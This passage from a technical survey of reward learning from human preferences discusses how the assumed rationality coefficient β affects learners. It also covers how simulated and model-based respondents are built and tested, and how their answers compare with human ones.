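Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues therefore give every candidate weight vector a length of 1, so that different values of β can be compared. Kaufmann and colleagues add that an experimenter cannot identify β from the answers without knowing the reward behind them.

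Values of β from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Mindermann and colleagues used a β of 0.5 in simulations where a typical weight vector has a length of about 23. Ghosal and colleagues scale weight vectors to length 1 and use a default β of 1. With that scaling, Mindermann and colleagues would need a β of about 12 to produce the same answers, so their lower β does not mean that their simulated respondent is less careful.

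If nothing in the task has a known scale, a wrong β may do no harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly if the person follows the Boltzmann model and the learner knows exactly how they behave. In the example, both learners agree that the daytime flight is better at equal prices. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a wrong β as a rescaled reward, and finds that the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch. Small errors in β cause little loss because they change only decisions between nearly equal options.

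These results are about learners with plenty of evidence. After five answers, a learner is still close to its prior, and β also determines how far each answer moves it.

### Why guessing high usually does more harm

In this example, the candidates R1 and R2 from the first section give opposite rankings of two flights, each with a gap of 1. The traveller's true β is 1. The learner keeps asking about new pairs of flights with the same gap until one candidate reaches a probability of 95%. The second column of the table gives the lead a candidate needs, which is how many more answers must favour it than the other.

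| Assumed β | Lead needed to stop | Average number of answers | Chance of stopping on the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| 1 | 3 | 5.9 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12.9 | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 26 | under 0.001% |

All four learners stop with a reported confidence of 95%, but the one that assumes β = 3 is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The learners that assume too low a β are right more than 95% of the time, but each halving of the assumed β roughly doubles the number of questions they ask.

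Ghosal and colleagues argue for the same asymmetry with three propositions. The strongest is that when a person picks an option worse than the best one by Δ, the likelihood of their true reward is at most e^(−β̂Δ), a bound that falls exponentially as β̂, the assumed β, rises. If a traveller with reward R1 clicks on flight B by mistake, the likelihood of R1 is 0.27 at β̂ = 1, 0.05 at β̂ = 3 and 0.007 at β̂ = 5.

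They also show that a higher β̂ makes the learner more confident, though the proof compares only the two extremes. At β̂ = 0 the learner ignores the answer and keeps its prior, while at infinite β̂ it treats each choice as a hard constraint. Between these extremes, confidence doesn't always rise steadily.

The remaining proposition is meant to show that a low guess is still a good choice when people make no mistakes. It states that the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate for every β̂, meaning that no other candidate makes the answers more probable. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim fails once it is included. For example, suppose another candidate, R3, values flight A at 3 and flight B at 0. A faultless traveller with reward R1 picks A. At β̂ = 1 this answer has a probability of 0.73 under R1 and 0.95 under R3, so the learner favours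 R3. The weaker claim that a faultless answer is at least as probable under the true reward as under random answering does hold.

### Tests on a coloured grid

The evidence from simulation is better than that proof. Ghosal and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid with tiles in four colours, a reward for each colour, and 1,000 candidate rewards. The simulated respondent demonstrates a path, compares two paths, or chooses when a robot should stop. The learner gets five answers. The researchers scaled regret so that 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than acting at random.

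One study compared a learner that assumes β = 1, one that knows the true β, and one that first fits β in a calibration phase. To calibrate, the respondent answers five questions about each of four rewards known to the learner, which then picks the β that makes those 20 answers most likely. The fitted values missed the true ones by only about 0.05 on average, though these respondents did follow the Boltzmann formula that the learner assumed.

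When respondents were much noisier than β = 1, the default learner had far higher regret than the other two, which performed about equally well. When respondents were more reliable than β = 1, its regret was about as low as the others', but its estimates of the reward had a higher squared error. Ghosal and colleagues explain that rewards with quite different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Inaccurate numbers are therefore fine on a grid where the learner infers every reward from the answers, but they are a problem for a learner that has to compare an inferred reward with a price.

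Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar asymmetry with another method. They generated demonstrations at four values of β, from nearly random to nearly optimal behaviour, and trained a learner on each set with β fixed at each of the four values. They scored each learner by the probability it gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, learners did best with β set below its true value. Overall, setting β slightly too low worked better than setting it too high.

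### Respondents with a bias

People also err in ways that no β reproduces. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases by changing how the respondent calculates the value of each position on the grid. The myopic respondent discounts future rewards too heavily. The extremal one attends to the most intense moment of a path and neglects the rest. The optimistic one overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and reversing the sign of this bias makes it pessimistic. Each respondent then answers by applying the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 to the distorted values.

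Fitting β to demonstrations reduced regret for the myopic and extremal respondents. When respondents had both biases, regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted one and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases exactly, with standard errors of about 0.1. For myopic demonstrations, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default learner closer to the fitted one, so part of the gain is available without calibration. Raising the default to 5 widened the gap.

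Fitting β did not help with optimism, and regret rose as the respondent became more optimistic or pessimistic. One reason is that the best-fitting β varied a lot between rewards, so a value fitted on the calibration rewards did not carry over to others. Another is that under extreme optimism all the candidate rewards matched the behaviour about equally poorly, so the learner had no grounds for preferring the true one.

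Fitting β failed differently under extreme myopia. The fitted value was stable across rewards and the Boltzmann formula matched the behaviour closely, but it matched about equally well for every candidate reward. An experimenter who checks only how well the response model predicts behaviour would miss this problem. The results also depended on the type of question. Fitting helped over a narrower range of discounting for myopic comparisons, and the improvement for myopic stop commands was not significant.

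### Which step the error damages

Ghosal and colleagues simulated a respondent with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop commands. To separate β's effect on choosing questions from its effect on interpreting answers, they gave each of these two steps either the true values or a default of 1, which makes four combinations.

Knowing the true β values helped most with choosing which questions to ask. With the default β = 1, the learner overestimates the reliability of this respondent's demonstrations, which are close to random, and underestimates that of the comparisons, which are almost free of errors. Once the learner does ask for comparisons, underestimating their reliability does little damage to how it interprets the answers.

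The result changed when the default β was too high for every type of feedback. In a second test, the learner assumed a β of 10, while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop commands. The learner still mostly asked for demonstrations, which was the right choice, but its results suffered because it treated them as more reliable than they were. In a third test, β was again too high for every type, but comparisons were the most reliable. There, the default made the learner worse at both choosing what to ask for and interpreting the answers.

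The best type of question depends on β, even if β is the same for every type. Comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β. A careless person (low β) who can demonstrate any path will often pick one that reveals little about the reward, whereas a comparison lets the learner offer two paths that differ in a useful way. This result undermines the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons.

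### Seven people

The same paper reports a study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each saw five rewards in turn and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The figure on the screen moved six steps a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the participant pressed nothing. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

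The researchers fitted β on four of each person's five rewards and tested the learner on the fifth, which gave 35 trials. Compared with β = 1, fitting improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the improvement was clearer when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). Fitting made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because participants answered them almost perfectly.

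This is evidence from real people that a single default can fail when one type of question is much harder than another. But the 35 trials came from seven people, so they are not independent, and the researchers built the difference in difficulty into the interface. A project that uses only easy comparisons has less to gain from replacing the default.

### Choosing β without any data

Guessing a low β is the easiest precaution. Mindermann and colleagues give the same reasoning in their appendix. They warn that a low β is inefficient and a high one can overfit, and they single out β as the parameter that may need tuning to data from the application. A low guess leads to extra questions and can also interfere with a stopping rule. At an assumed β of 0.5, the question about flights A and B is worth only 0.04 bits, versus 0.16 at β = 1. If the learner subtracts 0.05 bits from each question's value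 to account for the traveller's time, it will end the session before asking anything.

Some extra questions are unavoidable if people really are unreliable. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, work out how many answers a learner needs to estimate d weights to within an error ε. Their model is the Bradley-Terry formula with randomly drawn questions and a weight vector of length 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number is

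$$n \approx \begin{cases} d/(\beta^2\varepsilon^2) & \text{if } \beta \text{ is below about } 1 \\ d/(\beta\varepsilon^2) & \text{if } \beta \text{ is between about } 1 \text{ and } 1/\varepsilon \\ d/\varepsilon & \text{if } \beta \text{ is above about } 1/\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

An experimenter who assumes β = 0.5 should plan to collect about four times as many answers as one who assumes β = 1. Once β exceeds 1/ε, more careful respondents no longer reduce the number of answers needed.

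*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) instead sets β to infinity in its method, AMPLe, but gives the likelihood a minimum value so that one mistaken answer cannot rule out the person's true preferences. The paper argues that with a finite β and randomly chosen questions, the estimate may never settle on those preferences, however many answers arrive. With an infinite β, the answer A no longer favours R3 over R1, because both candidates rank A higher.

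The drawback is that the learner ignores what mistakes reveal about the size of a gap. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) note that a faultless person always picks the better option, however small its advantage, while someone who occasionally picks the other one shows that the two are close. They find that a less reliable teacher can therefore be more informative. But their learner knows each teacher's β in advance, and a learner that assumes the wrong β can misjudge the gap, as with Alice's 73%. It is safer to measure the gap by varying the surcharge, because Alice picks each flight half the time when the surcharge equals the gap, whatever her β.

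An experimenter who does not want to fix β can put a prior on it and average over its possible values. Bobu and colleagues keep a probability for every combination of candidate reward and β on a grid. Suppose the learner starts with equal probabilities for β = 1 and β = 3, and the traveller's first two answers contradict each other on pairs with a gap of 1. Such a contradiction is much more likely at β = 1, so the probability of β = 1 rises to 0.81 and the learner gives later answers less weight.

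The grid of β values can be coarse. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used about ten values on a logarithmic scale to predict where a walking person would go, and did significantly better than with one fixed value. When the person stepped around a spill that the robot did not know about, the belief moved towards low β and the predictions became less certain. Using several values adds computation, since ten values of β with a million candidate rewards make ten million combinations to update after each answer.

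A prior also cannot supply information that the answers lack. If β = 1 with a gap of 1 and β = 3 with a gap of 0.33 start out equally probable, they stay equally probable no matter how many equal-price queries Alice answers. The average gap of 0.67 exceeds the surcharge of 0.5, so the learner pays it. That choice is sensible, with an expected regret of 0.08 against 0.25 for the red-eye, but it depends entirely on the prior.

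A separate β for each type of question addresses the failure in the study with seven people. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) goes further and varies β from one comparison to the next, according to the expected reliability of the answer. Without data, though, each additional β is another guess. If every β is wrong by the same factor, the error may only rescale the reward, but if the ratios between them are wrong, the learner gives some types of answer too much weight. The experimenter can often guess which type of question people answer more reliably, for example untimed comparisons rather than hurried demonstrations, but can rarely guess the ratio between the βs.

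Finally, the experimenter can repeat the analysis over a range of β and report where the conclusion changes. This multiplies the number of training runs. Bajgar and colleagues combined four true values of β with four assumed values, three amounts of data and 30 random seeds, which took 1,440 training runs of 2 to 15 minutes each.

A range of error rates is easier to defend than a range of β. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) draws β between 0.1 and 10 for its simulated users and adds other sources of error, so most of them answer wrongly 15% to 40% of the time. An earlier study had measured human error rates of 12% to 37%. If pairs of flights typically differ by 1 on the price scale, and all mistakes come from the Boltzmann formula, those human rates correspond to a β between about 0.5 and 2. At a surcharge of 0.5, the learner books Alice the daytime flight over that whole range, except for a tie at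 the upper end. At a surcharge of 0.7, the booking would change at β = 1.4, and the experimenter could report only that the booking depends on how carefully Alice answers.

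## Simulating answers with programmed respondents

A simulated respondent needs a true reward and a rule for turning that reward into answers. The experimenter can take the reward from an existing task, as in robot control benchmarks, or draw it at random, as Mindermann and colleagues did for flights.

### From a faultless oracle to a fallible respondent

The simplest respondent is an oracle, which adds up the true reward of each option and always picks the higher total. Lee and colleagues start from an oracle in their benchmark, B-Pref, and add five parameters that make it fallible. The options are two short clips of a simulated robot, and the program handles each query in four steps:

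1. If both clips earn less than a threshold δ_skip, it skips the query.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold δ_equal, it answers "equal".
3. Otherwise it draws a winner from the Boltzmann formula with rationality coefficient β. Before adding up the rewards, it multiplies the reward at step t of a clip of length H by γ^(H−t). A γ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip.
4. With probability ε, it reports the losing clip instead of the winner.

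Lee and colleagues call a respondent with γ below 1 myopic, although it gives less weight to the start of the clip rather than to the future. At γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

The benchmark has six respondent types, the oracle and five others that each change one of its settings. The last column shows how each type responds to the two flights worth 2 and 1.

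| Type | Setting | Answer to "A or B?" |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, everything else off | Always A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | A with probability 0.73 |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 0.9 |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | None if δ_skip is above 2 |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | "Equal" if δ_equal is above 1 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Always A, since a booking has only one step |

Settings can also be combined. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the respondent answers A with probability 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or 0.68.

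Because rewards have a different scale in each task, Lee and colleagues set both thresholds at 10% of what the robot currently earns, on average, over the length of a clip. The thresholds rise as the robot improves, so the respondent skips clips that it would once have judged and calls larger differences a tie. Lee and colleagues did not rescale β, so Stoc can have a different error rate in each task.

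### What B-Pref's experiments showed

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE lets the robot explore before the first query and rescores all its past experience whenever the reward estimate changes. The score is the true reward the robot earns, divided by what it earns when trained on the true reward directly. On the robot-arm tasks, the score is the success rate.

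PEBBLE did better than the other algorithm in most tasks. Both learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, which never give a wrong answer, and often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. Training on softened labels, with 0.95 in place of 1, hardly improved results with Mistake.

On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than the oracle. Equal may have helped because an oracle picks a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, while a tie shows that they are close.

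The same robot was used to compare ways of choosing queries. Asking about the clips whose outcome the learner was least sure of worked better than asking at random, but spreading the queries widely over the robot's behaviour worked no better than random. The Equal respondent answered more of the uncertain queries with a tie, but the robot still ended up with a higher reward.

### What has changed since

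Later studies have mostly kept B-Pref's approach and changed the errors. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to withstand Mistake, the most damaging error type in B-Pref. The method compares each answer with the current reward estimate's prediction, then trains on answers that fit reasonably well, sets aside those that fit badly, and reverses those that fit worst. It clearly outperformed earlier methods when answers were noisy. But this simulated respondent contradicts the true reward only by mistake, whereas a person's surprising answer may reveal a preference that the learner has not yet picked up. Reversing that answer would train the learner on the opposite preference.

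Errors can also follow a pattern. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates respondents whose mistakes depend on what the clips contain, such as how similar the clips are. A filter designed for uniformly random mistakes had more trouble detecting these errors because they correlate with features of the behaviour.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users, each with their own weights on three features of behaviour, and corrupts 16% or 28% of their answers. Those rates fall within the 12% to 37% that an earlier study measured in people. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) tests higher error rates and finds that its method performs much worse once more than 50% of the feedback is wrong. This is a stress test more than a model of people, since answers to two-option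 questions point the learner in the wrong direction if more than half of them are wrong. The software library in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends simulation from comparisons to six types of feedback.

### Matched tests and the inverse crime

The AIRD experiments are matched tests, in which the respondent answers by the same response model that the learner assumes. Success in a matched test is evidence that the learner's inference works, but it doesn't show whether people would answer as the model assumes.

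Researchers on inverse problems, who work out causes from measurements, call this practice an "inverse crime". *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) traces the term to a 1992 textbook on wave scattering by Colton and Kress, who used it for generating synthetic data with the same model that later interprets them, and warned that this makes the problem trivial. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), on inferring asteroid shapes, warns that the practice leads to overconfident solutions and exaggerates how much detail a method can recover.

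Wirgin defends the inverse crime because a method can fail even when its model is exactly right. His example is locating a mirror from a single measurement of a reflected wave. The measurement fits infinitely many positions, spaced half a wavelength apart. A matched test shows this ambiguity, and also shows that a second measurement at another frequency would resolve it. Similarly, a matched test with an unknown β would show that equal-price questions cannot separate Alice's β from the size of her preference, but that varying the surcharge can.

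A matched test is therefore a good place to start. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a paper on imaging the inside of an object from electrical measurements, describes this test as a first check that the program works, followed by a test on simulated data from an independent model.

*Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) offers another defence, which applies to comparisons between methods. It uses one process to create both training and test images, and argues that a different process might lower the quality of every result but should not change the ranking of the methods. The ranking did hold when the researchers varied the strength of the blur in the test images.

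That was a small change, however, and so is the one in *AdjointFlow* (2026), which tests its method on data from less accurate versions of the solver that produced its training data. Giving the respondent a β of 2 and the learner a β of 1 is a similarly small change, since both still follow the Boltzmann formula. *Asteroid models* recommends larger changes, including noise of a different form from what the method assumes. For a reward learner, that means respondents whose errors no value of β can reproduce.

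### Crossed tests

In a crossed test, the respondent and the learner use different response models. The experimenter draws up a table with respondent types as rows and the learner's assumed models as columns. The table should include the matched pairs for reference, and at least one respondent that none of the assumed models can reproduce. B-Pref includes several respondent types but would fill only one column, because both of its algorithms assume the Bradley-Terry model for every respondent.

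Every cell uses the same true rewards, options and number of queries, so differences between cells come only from the response models. Each learner runs once with the queries it chooses and once with random ones, so that the experimenter can tell whether choosing the queries helped.

Each cell needs two scores, regret and log loss. Log loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward, so it penalises misplaced confidence. If the true reward is not among the candidates, the experimenter can compute log loss on held-out answers instead.

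The table below shows illustrative values calculated from the formulas, not experimental results. The candidates R1 and R2 rank every pair of flights in opposite orders. Half the pairs are close, with a gap of 1, and half are wide, with a gap of 3. After three answers, the learner books one of two flights that differ by 1, so a wrong booking has a regret of 1.

The Boltzmann learner assumes β = 1. It assigns a value of 0.72 bits to a wide pair and 0.16 to a close one, so it selects only wide pairs when it can choose. The slip learner assumes that 20% of answers are wrong regardless of the gap. It assigns all pairs the same value, so its selection is no different from random.

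There are three respondents. The Boltzmann respondent has β = 1 and gets 27% of close pairs and 5% of wide ones wrong. The slipping respondent gets 20% of both wrong. The inattentive respondent gets 10% of close pairs wrong but 40% of wide ones, like a traveller who often overlooks the long layover that makes one flight much worse. Each cell gives the average regret, then the average log loss.

| Respondent | Boltzmann learner, chosen queries | Boltzmann learner, random queries | Slip learner |
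|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 0.007 / 0.03 (matched) | 0.05 / 0.14 (matched) | 0.07 / 0.20 |
| Slipping | 0.10 / 0.38 | 0.14 / 0.39 | 0.10 / 0.28 (matched) |
| Inattentive | 0.35 / 1.48 | 0.28 / 0.84 | 0.16 / 0.39 |

A learner that makes no queries has a regret of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.69. In the matched test, choosing queries cuts the Boltzmann learner's regret from 0.05 to 0.007. When the respondent makes slips, choosing queries cuts regret only from 0.14 to 0.10. With the inattentive traveller, it makes the learner perform worse, because the learner selects the wide pairs that it models as easy. Its log loss is twice that of a learner that makes no queries.

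The Boltzmann learner with chosen queries and the slip learner have the same regret against the slipping respondent, but the slip learner has the lower log loss because its wrong predictions are less confident. The slip learner is also the safer choice for an experimenter who does not know which row describes real travellers, since its regret never exceeds 0.16. However, its regret is 0.07 instead of 0.007 if travellers follow the Boltzmann formula.

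The log loss of 0.38 is a mean over uneven runs. About 90% of them have a log loss below 0.05, and the rest have one above 3. An experimenter should therefore report the spread across runs as well as the mean. With 30 simulated travellers per cell, a regret of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is too large to distinguish it from 0.14 if each cell uses different travellers. Using the same travellers in both cells can reduce the error in the difference.

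### How programmed answers differ from human ones

Several studies have trained the same methods on both programmed and human answers. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, compared three ways of modelling the reward behind people's choices between clips. The standard way scores each moment separately. An LSTM, a neural network with a memory, also takes earlier moments into account, and the Preference Transformer additionally learns which moments matter most. The programmed respondent was an oracle, and the researchers gave the human answers themselves. These are the average scores on four datasets of walking and hopping robots, where 100 is expert performance:

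| Reward model | Programmed answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| LSTM | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |

The LSTM scored highest with programmed answers, and the Preference Transformer scored highest with human answers. Scores on some of the datasets varied widely over the eight runs, so the order is uncertain, but the drop of about 15 points for the other two models is hard to dismiss. Someone who had tested only with programmed answers would have had little reason to choose the Preference Transformer for these robots.

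The human and programmed answers often disagreed. In one query, the programmed oracle chose a robot that was closer to its goal but had flipped over, while the person chose the other one. The oracle had correctly applied its reward, which ignored flipping over. Adding noise to the oracle's answers would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the reward, not the response model.

An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They compared their own method, which learns behaviour directly from preferences without learning a reward, with two versions of the Preference Transformer. One version uses the CQL algorithm to turn the learned reward into behaviour, and the other uses IQL. The CQL version did much worse with programmed answers than with human ones, while the other two methods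 performed about the same with both. An and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat the two kinds of answer as interchangeable, although their own method still had the best average with both.

Other comparisons found smaller gaps. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), crowd workers' answers gave results competitive with programmed ones in most environments. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with programmed answers and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the drop comes from one dataset of a walking robot, where the score fell from 108 to 91. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, the new method beat an older one whether the ratings were human or simulated.

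Programmed answers therefore often identify the better method, but not reliably. They are most likely to pick the wrong one when the methods differ in how they interpret a clip, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, because an oracle that adds up rewards suits some interpretations better than others.

### Personal, contextual and changing

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that respondents like B-Pref's are too simple. They call the benchmark a promising step but object that it doesn't draw on research into cognitive biases or on data from people. In their view, a model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert can demonstrate a task that a novice can only judge. A doctor may check a medical system's output more carefully than the average person checks a phone assistant. People also learn, tire and lose interest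 during a session.

An experimenter can program some of this. Each simulated traveller could have a different β, which could fall from 3 to 1 over a session, raising the error rate on a pair with a gap of 1 from 5% to 27%. But without human data, the starting value, final value and speed of decline are all guesses.

Lee and colleagues keep their respondents simple, changing one setting at a time to isolate its effect. If a learner does badly with Myopic, short-sightedness is the cause, but if the respondent is also tired and careless, the experimenter has to rerun the test with each trait separately to find out why. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that simple models are popular because they keep learning tractable, and that realistic ones will probably make it harder.

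When there are no human answers to fit, the simple respondents are more useful. They support conditional statements, such as how much regret rises if 10% of answers are slips, and a later study can measure whether people slip that often. Traits can also worsen each other's effects, so it makes sense to finish with a run that combines them, which B-Pref's program allows. Lindner and El-Assady's criticism applies fully when someone presents the simulated score as a forecast of how the method will do with people.

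### What a simulation-only study can establish

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) presents a method for adjusting assistive robots, such as exoskeletons, to their users. In each query, the user tries a new setting and compares it with the previous one, which Park and Collins assume takes two minutes. The learner has to determine how the settings affect outcomes such as the user's energy use, and which outcomes the user cares about.

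Park and Collins simulated 30 users, each with a randomly drawn true reward, and compared three ways of choosing queries. With random queries, the learner needed 958 answers to predict preferences with 10% error. It needed 563 with expected information gain, and 413 with their own rule, which also considers how a query improves later ones. Their rule would save each user about 18 hours compared with random queries, although 413 queries would still take nearly 14 hours. These counts depend heavily on the difficulty of the test. When Park and Collins left out pairs with a small gap in reward, their rule needed only about 50 queries.

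Expected information gain lost its advantage over the random baseline as the number of outcomes grew, and with the most outcomes tested it needed more queries than the baseline did.

Park and Collins also ran a partly crossed test. Their learner assumes that outcomes and rewards vary smoothly in a particular way, and they tested it on users drawn from three other families of functions. After 1,000 queries the error was 6.4% to 7.7%, compared with 6.9% for users who fit the assumption. Leaving out outcomes that mattered to the user raised the error sharply, while including irrelevant ones did modest harm. This suggests that a study with people should measure any outcome that might plausibly matter.

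The simulated users in all four families answered queries in the same way. The program adds Gaussian noise to the reward of each setting and picks the setting with the higher result, while the learner assumes the Boltzmann formula and fits β. The two models give choice probability curves of nearly the same shape, so the learner's assumed response model nearly matches how the simulated users answer. Park and Collins state that they have not yet validated the method with people. Every query compares the setting just tried with the one before it, so a tendency to favour the more recent setting would bias every answer a user gives. None of the 30 simulated users had this tendency.

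## Using trained models as stand-in respondents

A programmed respondent makes only the mistakes someone wrote into it, so an experimenter who cannot run a study can instead use one trained on human data.

Two kinds of trained model commonly stand in for human respondents. The first is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices that scores each option, and a formula turns the scores into answer probabilities. The second is a general language model instructed to answer as a particular person. Replacing human feedback with simulated judgements of this sort goes back to AlpacaFarm (2023).

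### Sampling answers from a reward model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tests an active learner that improves a chatbot by asking which of two replies is better. The simulated respondent is a reward model built on Google's large language model Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scores both replies, uses the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 to convert the scores into the probability that each is preferred, and samples an answer accordingly.

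For each prompt, the learner generates 16 replies and queries the pair on which its 100 reward networks disagree most. When one prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, this rule favours a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" over one between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which would reveal nothing. After fewer than 20,000 answers, the chatbot did as well as one trained on 200,000 answers collected in advance. Part of that reduction comes from updating the chatbot as answers arrive, not from the choice of queries. The paper's projected thousandfold reduction for a million answers is an extrapolation.

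Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because the respondent is far more complex than the learner, a much smaller model with 9 billion parameters. This is a good argument about the reward. A reward model trained on human choices could pick up whether a robot had flipped over, which the oracle in the study by Kim and colleagues ignored. A small learner also can't fully reproduce a much larger network's scores, just as it couldn't fully reproduce what a person wants.

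But the argument does not extend to the response model. The learner assumes the Bradley-Terry formula and the respondent follows it, so this is a matched test. The same reward model also computes the final score, which is the average probability that it prefers the trained chatbot's reply to the original chatbot's on 1,000 new prompts. If the chatbot learns to exploit a flaw in the reward model, its score goes up.

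### What the Bradley-Terry sampler builds in

The sampler's answers depend only on the difference between two scores, so they don't reflect fatigue or a bias toward the first reply on the screen, and they never include ties. Its preferences also can't form a cycle, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that a person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different attribute dominates each comparison.

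Training a reward model on many people's pooled answers also introduces a less obvious assumption, that differences between people are inconsistency within one person. Suppose that 73% of travellers always pick the daytime flight and 27% always pick the red-eye. A reward model trained on their pooled answers learns a reward gap of 1 between the two flights, and the sampler then behaves like one indecisive traveller with β = 1. Over three queries of this kind, the sampler gives inconsistent answers 59% of the time, although every real traveller is fully consistent. A learner tuned on the sampler would treat a real traveller's answers as much less reliable than they are.

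This reward model would still pass a standard calibration check. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, and 73% of the answers do favour the daytime flight. The paper also finds that calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with a reward model's benchmark accuracy, so an experimenter who wants a sampler should check both.

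Pooling can reverse the ranking. Suppose 60% of travellers prefer flight A by 1 point, the other 40% prefer flight B by 10, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although B is better on average by 3.4 points. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that when preferences depend on something the learner does not observe, and pairs are drawn uniformly, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their average probability of winning and not by their expected value. The paper adds that this order can also fail when pairs are drawn in other ways, as it did in 107 of its 153 test conditions.

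The experimenter can easily fix some of this because the scores and the formula are separate. They can keep the scores and replace the formula with, for example, one that gives the wrong answer 20% of the time regardless of the gap between scores. This gives a crossed test with a reward learned from people.

### The average, the spread and the individual

A stand-in can be right about the average answer, meaning how a hundred travellers would split between two flights. It can be right about the spread across people, meaning which preferences exist and how common each is. Or it can be right about one person's answer to one query. Each of these corresponds to a different part of Bayes' rule:

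$$\underbrace{P(q \mid Q)}_{\text{average answer}} = \sum_R \underbrace{P(q \mid Q, R)}_{\text{one person's answer}}\;\underbrace{P(R)}_{\text{spread}}$$

To infer one person's reward, a learner needs a response model that gives the probability of every answer, not only the most likely one, because the size of each update depends on these probabilities. The spread of rewards is useful as a prior, and enough answers can correct a poor prior unless it rules out the true reward. An error in the response model, however, affects every update.

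The average does not determine either of the other two. The 73% in the example could come from identical travellers with β = 1 or from two groups of travellers who make no errors. The average matters more to a developer who wants a single reward for everybody, as with a chatbot, but then it has to be right for each query.

### Asking a language model to be someone

To use a language model as the respondent, the experimenter describes a person in the prompt, adds the query and reads off the answer, without a formula for how people choose. The model can make mistakes that no value of β would produce, such as favouring whichever option is listed first. The drawback is that the experimenter cannot calculate regret, because the prompt describes a person and does not specify a reward function. As with real people, the experimenter can only score the learner on how well it predicts further answers.

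Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the same experiment on people and on simulated versions of them. They recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. Each participant had up to four conversations on different themes, talking to four chatbots side by side and ranking them after each conversation. The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and own description of how an AI should behave. The simulated user either ranked the participant's actual conversations or, in a second condition, held its own conversations and ranked those.

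The simulated users got the averages nearly right. Kirk and colleagues used all the rankings to fit each chatbot one score from the simulated users and one from the humans. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99 in the first condition and 0.98 in the second. Each correlation is based on only four chatbots, though, and in the first condition the top two swapped places.

*DSArena* (2026), which compares 12 AI systems that analyse data, is less encouraging, even with newer models. On 500 comparisons, three language models acting as judges agreed with human votes 66% to 67% of the time, and their rankings of the 12 systems correlated only weakly to moderately with the human ranking. The judges gave more weight than people did to statistical justification and less to clear visual presentation. Some of the mismatch may be chance, because 500 votes spread over 66 pairs average fewer than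 eight votes per pair.

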